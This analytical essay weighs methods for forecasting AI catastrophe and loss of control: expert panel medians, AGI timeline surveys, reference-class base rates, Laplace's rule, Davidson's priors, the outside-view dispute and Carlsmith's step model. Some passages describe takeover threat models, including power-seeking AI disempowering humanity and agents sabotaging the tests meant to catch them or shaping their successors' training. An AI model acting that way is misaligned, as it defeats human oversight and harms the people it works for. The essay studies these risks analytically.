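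The panel forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This is a different event from loss of control, and either could happen without the other.

Panellists answered under two assumptions about the state of AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert answers and the yearly rates they imply if "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

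| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate to 2030 | Rate 2030–2050 | Rate 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

Under rapid progress, for example, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe falls from 99% in 2030 to 95% in 2050, which gives a yearly rate of ln(0.99 / 0.95) / 20, or 0.21%. Between 2050 and 2100, the yearly rate halves even though the total probability of a catastrophe doubles, because the 5-point increase is spread over 50 years.

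The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the answers for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than 12 to 1. Panellists explained that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which may be why the ratio is highest for the earliest date.

Under rapid progress, the rate is nearly constant to 2050, although one might expect more danger once the powerful AI exists than while companies are still building it. This may result from rounding. If the median for 2030 had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the first rate would be 0.11% and the second 0.23%, about double the first.

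The three medians need not describe any one person's view either. At each date the median is the middle answer, and different people can supply it. These invented experts have medians of 1%, 5% and 10%, exactly as in the rapid scenario:

| Expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate over the three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | Rises throughout |
| B | 1% | 2% | 10% | Falls, then rises |
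| C | 4% | 8% | 9% | Falls throughout |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% | Level, then halves |

None of the three expects the rate to stay level and then halve. To find out what experts think about timing, a researcher would have to calculate each person's rates and then take the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method for a different quantity, AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. The median of respondents' individual shares was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. In the rapid case, dividing the two group medians (10% for AI-related catastrophes and 15% for all causes) also gives 67%, but the two methods can give different results.

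In the same wave, experts also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62% and thought that, if it happened, it was as likely as not to come by 2035. That makes 31% by 2035 and another 31% in the following 15 years. If no such disaster has happened yet, the chance of one in a given year is about 4% in both periods. The rate doesn't fall in the longer second period because its 31 points come out of only the 69% of futures in which nothing has happened by 2035.

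### Multiplying the chance of arrival by the danger

Another method starts from the arrival of AGI:

P(catastrophe by year T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T | AGI by T)

This leaves out catastrophes that happen without AGI, which a forecaster would have to add separately.

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, can supply the first factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A note to the same article instead defines it as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher bar than the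 90th percentile, so the two definitions could give different dates.

Strictly, respondents forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming such agreement occurs, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

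Multiplying these fractions by 80% gives the chance that AGI has arrived by each date. The table then uses a 10% probability of catastrophe given arrival, purely as an illustration. The last column assumes that any catastrophe comes exactly ten years after AGI and that arrivals are spread evenly between the dates the panel gave.

| By the end of | AGI has arrived | Catastrophe, no delay | Catastrophe, ten-year delay |
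|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2050 | 40% | 4% | 2.2% |
| 2065 | 60% | 6% | 4.7% |
| 2099 | 80% | 8% | 7.4% |

With the delay, the risk by 2039 falls by three quarters, but the risk before 2100 falls by less than a tenth, so only a forecaster with a distant end date can almost ignore it.

The length of the delay depends on the outcome in question. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi distinguishes four points: when AI has some capability, when people can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. These could be years apart. Loss of control corresponds most closely to the second, which might come well before anyone notices. Zvi also quotes Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such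 phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

Loss of control could even come before AGI, which would make the delay negative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control does not depend on AI being able to improve itself without people, and could begin to materialise today. An AI company might lose control of a system that is excellent at AI research but fails the panel's test for AGI because it is poor at, say, legal work.

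Forecasters also have to specify whether the second factor is a one-off risk or a continuing one. If AGI brings a one-off 10% risk, the total risk before 2100 is the same whether AGI arrives in 2040 or 2090. If it brings a continuing risk of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 45% if AGI arrives in 2040 and just under 10% if it arrives in 2090.

The danger may also be greater if AGI arrives early. If the one-off risk were 20% for arrival by 2039 and 5% for arrival later in the century, the panel's dates would give a 4% risk by 2039 instead of 2%, but a 7% risk before 2100 instead of 8%.

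### How far arrival dates move

Survey researchers can get very different forecast dates by changing how they describe the development being forecast. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports on the fourth round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

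When respondents were instead asked when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. This is hard to reconcile with the 2042 date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that were better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and in how they posed the questions may explain part of it. Perhaps people asked about "every occupation" think of the jobs they find hardest to imagine a machine doing.

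A forecast of catastrophe depends heavily on which of the two dates it uses. With the same illustrative 10% danger and no delay, the risk reaches 5% in 2042 under one wording and in 2098 under the other. The average yearly rate up to those dates is 0.28% and 0.07% respectively. By switching from the first wording to the second, a forecaster could cut the near-term risk to a quarter without changing any belief about how dangerous AI is.

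The 50% date for a whole group of respondents also depends partly on the analyst's method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves into one, and both steps call for judgement.

More specific milestones are easier to recognise but less informative about danger. In the 2023 survey round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. That is 19 years before the same survey's date for machines that are better than humans at everything.

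The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a milestone closer to loss of control, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it without any human researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

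In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than its April forecast, mainly because the group had improved how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027.

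The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it became later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

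Several of these methods start from the same estimate, so they are less independent than they look. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, calling it proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published enough detail, so his findings do not directly refute METR's estimate, but they are a good reason to doubt that a benchmark trend will carry over to all white-collar work by the end of 2027.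 Zvi agrees with the direction of the update and puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

If AI that can do all white-collar work immediately brings the illustrative 10% danger, the AI Futures Project's range gives a 3.5% to 6.5% risk before 2028, or about 3% to 6% a year. The dates from LEAP's experts give about 0.15% a year up to 2039. The rates differ by a factor of 20 to 40 even though both calculations assume equally dangerous AI. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project uses the more demanding one. However, the LEAP panel answered six months before METR's report, so some members may have changed their minds since.

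### Why the yearly rate may rise and then fall

The most direct reason to expect the rate to rise is that companies are giving AI more control over its own development. Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, report that AI agents led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still set the overall direction and approve major decisions, but AI companies expect to take them out of the process completely in 2027 or 2028.

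Pistillo and colleagues expect risk to increase sharply when companies hand over those decisions as well. An agent with goals its makers did not intend could shape the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem, and each generation would be more capable than the last. They give no probability for this, so their argument supports a rising rate but not an estimate of how high it will go. Mother Jones also reports that even people who worry about AI takeover mostly consider extreme outcomes more likely in a few years than in a few months.

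A forecaster's annual rate may fall later for a purely statistical reason. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that advanced AI carries a constant hazard of 10% a year and that it is harmless would start with a rate of 5%. The chance of 20 years without loss of control is 13.5% if AI is dangerous and 100% if it is harmless, so after such a period the probability that AI is dangerous is 12% by Bayes' theorem, and the rate falls to 1.2%. This drop comes from evidence that AI is probably harmless, not from AI becoming safer. The evidence would be much weaker if dangerous AI could behave well for years, or if each new generation of AI brought a new danger.

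The rate could also fall because people actually become safer, as Ord expects if humanity survives its current dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils" and traced it to technology that people are not yet wise enough to manage.

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this idea in *High risk, low reward*. In his model, existential risk is r per century for N centuries and much lower afterwards, so the chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)^N. At 20% per century, the chance is 64% if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and 11% if it lasts ten. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average.

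Thorstad is mainly interested in how much good reducing the risk does. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 16 extra centuries of human life if the risk stays that high for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century. If it stays that high for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. So people who think existential risk is high and argue that reducing it matters far more than anything else have to assume that the dangerous period will be short and the later risk tiny.

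Thorstad doubts that they can show this. If new technology is the source of the danger, then more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous, unless people also become much better at managing it. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how that would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. For example, a united humanity would care about everyone's safety, not just one nation's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so he reckons unification would make the risk at most 20 times as important to decision-makers. He thinks risk would have to fall by a far larger factor than that.

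Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Under certain conditions, risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the risk from AI comes from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to steer one towards it. And the result assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer that others pay.

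LEAP's rapid-progress medians do not show as large a drop in risk as Thorstad has in mind. The rate of 0.11% a year after 2050 is about 10% per century, a hundred times his example of a safe level. But the panel's event is much milder than an existential catastrophe, so the rate for existential catastrophes alone could be far lower.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance if a single AI-backed authority managed all other risks. This argument is crucial for loss of control. If people can build AI they have good reason to trust, it might check every later system, and the hazard rate would fall within years. If they have to solve the problem again for each generation of AI, the rate could stay high. In both cases, a hazard rate of 5% a year gives a 22% chance of losing control within five years. If the rate then drops to 0.1%, the total chance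 by 2100 is about 27%, but if it stays at 5%, the total is about 97%.

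## Finding a base rate for an event that has never happened

For ordinary events, good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case. AI loss of control has never happened, so they have to take a base rate from events that resemble an AI takeover in some way, such as the spread of a new species or the invention of a dangerous technology. Depending on which events they choose, the results can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

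### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the basic difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any single case belongs to countless classes, and each may have a different frequency. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. If John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, whether his doctor should send him there depends on which class the doctor uses.

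A base rate depends on which group of cases it is calculated from. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the choice of group the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for a consumptive Englishman in Madeira would be other consumptive Englishmen there. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, which eventually makes their statistics unreliable. The narrowest class for an AI takeover contains no past cases, so it can't provide a base rate.

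*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem of choosing a reference class affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. Any account of probability that gives real guidance has to say which facts should shape a belief, and that requires choosing between classes. Treating probability as pure personal opinion avoids the problem, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on the opinion. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar argument about predictions for single patients.

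According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual cases at once, but they cannot solve it for a single case. A hospital can therefore use such tools for its patients, but they would not solve the problem for someone forecasting loss of control, who has only one case.

AI takeover could belong to many reference classes, but the choice among them hardly matters if all the plausible ones give base rates between 1% and 3%. Some critics make the stronger claim that no class is useful because every past event is too different from AI takeover. If they are right, the base rates are worthless even when they agree.

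### Freitas-Groff's collection of classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers dozens of candidate base rates for two outcomes of superhuman AGI: human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control. The table gives the weighted arithmetic mean for each class over 50 years.

| Reference class | Past cases or estimates used | Extinction | Control of resources |
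|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Animals that died out or lost ground when humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | Technologies that could have seemed threatening or transformative | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths linked to AI, and projections of automation | 0.07% | 30.5% |
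| Consumer products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and the risk of death from defects | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and corporations | Their shares of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20.0% |

Freitas-Groff then combined the classes, setting the weights largely by intuition. The species class got the most weight, known extinction threats came second, and the others got far less. Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% to 4%.

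The figures of 0.03% and 4% come from averaging the same data in two ways. An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest figures, whereas a geometric mean treats each factor of ten alike. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%. Even after a forecaster has chosen the classes and weights, the type of average can change the answer by a factor of more than 100, as it does between 0.03% and 4%.

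In the species class, the same extinctions give very different base rates depending on which species the class includes. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If the class contains only humans, the base rate is 50%. If it contains all eight species of great ape, the average is 6.25%, because Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. If it contains all of the roughly 450 species of primate, the average is 0.1%.

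The forecaster also has to decide how fast AI would act. Humans took many thousands of years to do this damage, so at the same pace AI would cause almost no extinctions in its first 50 years. If the pace depends instead on the amount of computation performed, AI could go through the equivalent of human history in those 50 years. For the share of resources, Freitas-Groff weighted the two assumptions equally.

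This reference class gets the most weight because many arguments about AI apply to intelligence in general. They hold that any intelligent agent has reason to acquire resources. If so, intelligent animals should do this too, and their record is a partial test of the claim. One objection is that humans killed other species by hunting and spreading disease, which AI need not do. Freitas-Groff replies that these are both ways of expanding without regard to the neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. A stronger objection is that people are designing AI, whereas mammoths had no part in designing humans.

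Conquest looks like a natural comparison, but it is missing from the list. Freitas-Groff considered using figures on vanishing indigenous peoples, including a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out, but dropped them because they mostly reflect assimilation, not extinction. That is a good reason to leave them out of a base rate for extinction, but a much weaker reason to leave them out of one for loss of control, because a conquered people can survive and still have no say over its future.

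The other outcome, AI control of resources, has a range of 5% to 60% and a mean of about 16% to 26%. The 26%, which is the geometric mean for 50 years, is probably a mistake. The corresponding figure is 0.8% for the first ten years and 3.3% for all time, so the 50-year figure should be something like 2%. Since 2% is still far above the 0.03% for extinction, Freitas-Groff's main finding, that AI is much more likely to gain a large role than to kill everyone, does not depend on the 26%.

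Neither range is a probability of losing control. The second outcome, for example, would include an economy in which AI does 30% of the work under human direction. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the two ranges, which is consistent with almost any common view of that risk.

The 50-year averages start when superhuman AGI appears, so they match a forecast for 2070 only if that happens around 2020. Someone who expects superhuman AGI in 2040 should count 30 years of risk and allow for the chance that it never arrives.

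### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster can also skip analogies and count only the periods in which the event didn't happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

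For an event that has not happened in n trials, this gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. It is as if one had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance that the event also fails to happen in the next m trials is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the event happens at least once:

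P = m / (n + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so there have been about 70 years without loss of control. The chance of it in the next ten years is then 10/81, or 12%. Counting 10,000 years of civilisation instead gives 10/10,011, or 0.1%.

The rule offers no way to choose between these starting dates. The years before computers seem irrelevant because AI could not have escaped anyone's control then, but that was also true in 1970. Someone who starts counting when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 has four years and gets 10/15, or 67%. As the forecaster removes irrelevant years, the result depends less on evidence and more on the rule's starting assumption.

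That assumption is very aggressive, because with no trials yet, the rule gives the first one a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the researchers at Dartmouth should then have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time. If each month is a trial, the chance for the first year is 12/13, or 92%. By 2026 the unit hardly matters, because counting the time since Dartmouth as 70 yearly trials or 840 monthly ones gives almost the same probability for the next decade.

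The rule can also give inconsistent probabilities. For example, a forecaster might list nine ways in which people could first lose control of AI, only one of which can come first. None has happened in 70 years, so the rule gives each a 12.3% chance of happening in the next decade, which adds up to 111%. The forecaster can avoid this by applying the rule only to loss of control as a whole, but the rule provides no basis for choosing that level of description.

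The underlying idea is that someone who knows nothing about an event should give it a sizeable probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal illustrates where this leads. A man who knows little about volcanoes is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. He was right that he knew little, but most dramatic events one could name are very unlikely.

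Freitas-Groff's figure for earlier inventions comes from a variant of Laplace's rule that gives more prior weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. After n trials in which the event has not happened, it gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) for the next trial. About ten categories of past invention could have looked like extinction threats, and none caused extinction, so the rule gives the next one a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of doing so over ten years. Laplace's own rule would give 1/12, or 8.3%. Ten survivals are weak evidence whichever rule is used. If each category had carried a 37% risk, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving them all.

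### Davidson's repair

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to keep the useful part of Laplace's rule and replace its starting assumption. Davidson was forecasting the arrival of AGI, not loss of control, but the method is general. Davidson asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they have been isolated since 1956 and have heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI.

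The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 100 failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.
- The start time is when the failures begin to count.
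- The trial definition is a calendar year, or a given percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power used to train the largest AI system.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the formula becomes:

P = m / (n + m + X − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. For any event that has not happened by the end of 2026, the table uses the formula to give the chance that it will happen in the next ten years.

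| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 27% | 12% | 0.10% |
| 1/100 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| 1/300 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.10% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

When the first-trial probability is low, starting the count in 1956 or 2000 gives similar estimates, but starting at the dawn of civilisation still gives a very different one. Davidson handles very early start times by giving ancient years much less weight than modern ones, in proportion to population or economic growth.

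The estimate now depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson sets by looking at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and considers anything above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 hard to justify. The reference class problem therefore remains, but it is confined to one explicit number that other people can examine and dispute.

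The definition of a trial also matters. With each calendar year as one trial and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Defining trials by research effort raised it to 8%, and defining them by computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many trials. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

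Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence that it was far away, and this holds under most changes to the inputs. Within this framework, anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The method leaves out how capable AI has become, and Davidson meant people to add that evidence afterwards. In Epoch AI's account, Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. By late 2026 the omission more likely makes them too low, since forecasters who take current systems into account, such as the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project, expect advanced AI sooner.

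The method is harder to apply to loss of control. Davidson could look at how long people took to build technologies that they eventually built. There are no known cases of a civilisation losing control of its machines, so a forecaster would have to take the first-trial probability from classes like Freitas-Groff's. Failures are also harder to interpret. Another year of AI research without AGI is a failed attempt to build it, whereas a year without loss of control may only mean that no system was capable enough to cause it.

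### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Small disasters are more common than large ones, so a forecaster can measure how quickly the frequency falls as severity rises and extend the curve to extinction. titotal shows what happens with terrorism, where the data are about as good as one could hope for. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law:

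P(at least x deaths) is proportional to x^(−k)

If k is 1, an attack that kills at least ten times as many people is one tenth as likely. titotal extended the researchers' curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years, but advised readers not to take the number very seriously.

The extrapolation is uncertain partly because the data cover only about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and extinction lies about seven factors of ten beyond them. Over that distance, a small error in the slope, k, makes a large difference. If k is 1.5 instead of 1, the extrapolated probability falls by a factor of 10^3.5, or about 3,000. The researchers also found that the slope varied considerably over the 50 years, and new technology could change it again.

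The data for AI are far worse. Freitas-Groff tried the same exercise with a public database of AI incidents, which contained at most a few dozen fatal cases and more reasonably fewer than ten. Twelve versions of the calculation used different curves and different ways of counting victims. Nine put the yearly chance of AI killing eight billion people at zero, to the precision reported. The other three, all based on a type of power law, put it between 1 in 43,000 and about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff compares the exercise to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

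titotal expects that a proper trend in AI deaths would produce a very low probability of extinction, but that it would describe today's technology and not the future systems that people worry about. More data would not fix this mismatch, which is the main problem. To take over, a system would have to succeed at a long series of difficult tasks, including some that people are trying to stop it from completing, whereas a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has failed at its task. As AI becomes more reliable, deaths from such failures could fall while the risk of takeover rises.

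A forecaster might do better to count incidents that share a mechanism with loss of control, such as an AI agent ignoring an instruction to stop. But the number of such incidents also depends on how many agents people use and how closely they monitor those agents. Asking experts or AI models to forecast small and large harms separately avoids using a curve to extrapolate from one to the other, but relies on judgement instead.

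If someone dismisses a low estimate extrapolated from past data because future systems will be different, they cannot consistently cite a rising number of minor AI accidents as evidence that extinction is near.

### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists call a forecast based on past cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the present case the inside view. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Their record would have been a better guide than their plans. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded from such research that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate, provided people use both methods with equal skill.

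Long before large language models, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar past cases, applies to AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, held that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He compared the crude outside view to simple linear models, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear. Even if AI seemed to have no precedent, one could collect past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented and count how many came true.

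Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. An outside view needs cases that are nearly interchangeable, like successive essays by the same student. If the class isn't obvious, the forecaster has to invent one, usually with an answer already in mind. To show how arbitrary the choice can be, he asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

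This is the stronger claim, that no useful class exists, and Yudkowsky developed it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He describes three people who each put self-improving AI in a different class:

- One critic classes it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, and so expects nothing to happen.
- Hanson classes it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He extrapolates to an economy that doubles every week or two.
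- Yudkowsky, if he had to play, would class it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would expect a break with everything before.

When forecasters choose different reference classes, one of them can always say afterwards that the outcome resembled their class. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He thinks the outside view is legitimate when it is like drawing from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, so the next will probably be similar too. Farming and self-improving AI are too different to be treated as draws from the same barrel.

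Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single extrapolation. He sees the two views as ends of a continuum. Every forecast uses abstractions, and the question is how well grounded they are. "Farming" and "industry" describe things historians can measure, but "intelligence" and "self-improvement" leave out a great deal, so Hanson wanted to see how well other people's predictions using such terms had done. Yudkowsky would rather list the underlying events without labels and ask how much we can learn from them about AI. He thinks we would then learn very little from farming.

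Yudkowsky is right that the experiments don't support using the outside view for unprecedented events, since they involved essays and Christmas shopping, where people had plenty of similar cases to learn from. But his objection to Hanson's reference classes doesn't make causal reasoning reliable. In the same essay, he says he prefers causal reasoning that leads to weak, vague predictions. The later claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is strong and specific, so it needs much stronger reasoning to support it.

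Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, complained that people had started to use "outside view" for many unrelated things. Besides counting similar cases, they used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models with intuitive weights, and dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. Only some of these methods have good evidence behind them, and using the same name for all of them makes the others seem equally well supported. Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term and name the method they mean.

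This clears up some of the dispute. Freitas-Groff's species class is a count of past cases, though they are only distantly related to AI loss of control. Laplace's rule uses no similar cases. The critic's comparison with religious prophecies mostly reflects a suspicion of strange ideas.

### Using several classes together

Freitas-Groff accepts that people can play reference class tennis but thinks comparing reference classes is still informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them all at least shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a given probability. A forecaster can reach a high probability of extinction only by relying mainly on what humans did to other animals and treating humans as typical of intelligent newcomers, and a very low one only by grouping AI with asteroids and supernovae, which do not pursue goals or respond to human defences.

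Given this range, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 95% or at one in a billion may be right, but needs reasons specific to AI. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss dominates a decision. Most of the reference classes also do not support a probability of extinction above 50%.

By Bayes' theorem, raising the probability of extinction from Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean of about 4% to 10% requires evidence that is 2.7 times as likely if extinction is coming as it is if it isn't. Starting from the geometric mean of 0.03%, the evidence must be 370 times as likely. Two people could agree completely about the evidence and still reach very different probabilities because they averaged the same classes differently.

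Forecasters can also easily count evidence twice. A forecaster might choose the species class because advanced AI will pursue goals, then raise the resulting probability for the same reason. The base rate already reflects whatever justified the choice of class, so only features that distinguish AI from the other members of the class, such as being designed and tested by people, should change the probability.

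A range of base rates is not a confidence interval, because nobody drew the reference classes at random and the best one may be missing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard the lack of a suitable class as one reason governments should not base policy on such probabilities. Freitas-Groff calls the base rates a rough starting point that people should adjust with other arguments. The base rates are even rougher for loss of control, because almost every class in the collection measures deaths or shares of resources, and neither shows whether people could still take control back.

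## Breaking the event into steps and multiplying

A forecaster can list what would have to happen before people lost control of AI, estimate the chance of each step and multiply, rather than look for similar past events. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI systems with the wrong objectives will seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

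The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that make plans to pursue objectives, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
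| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

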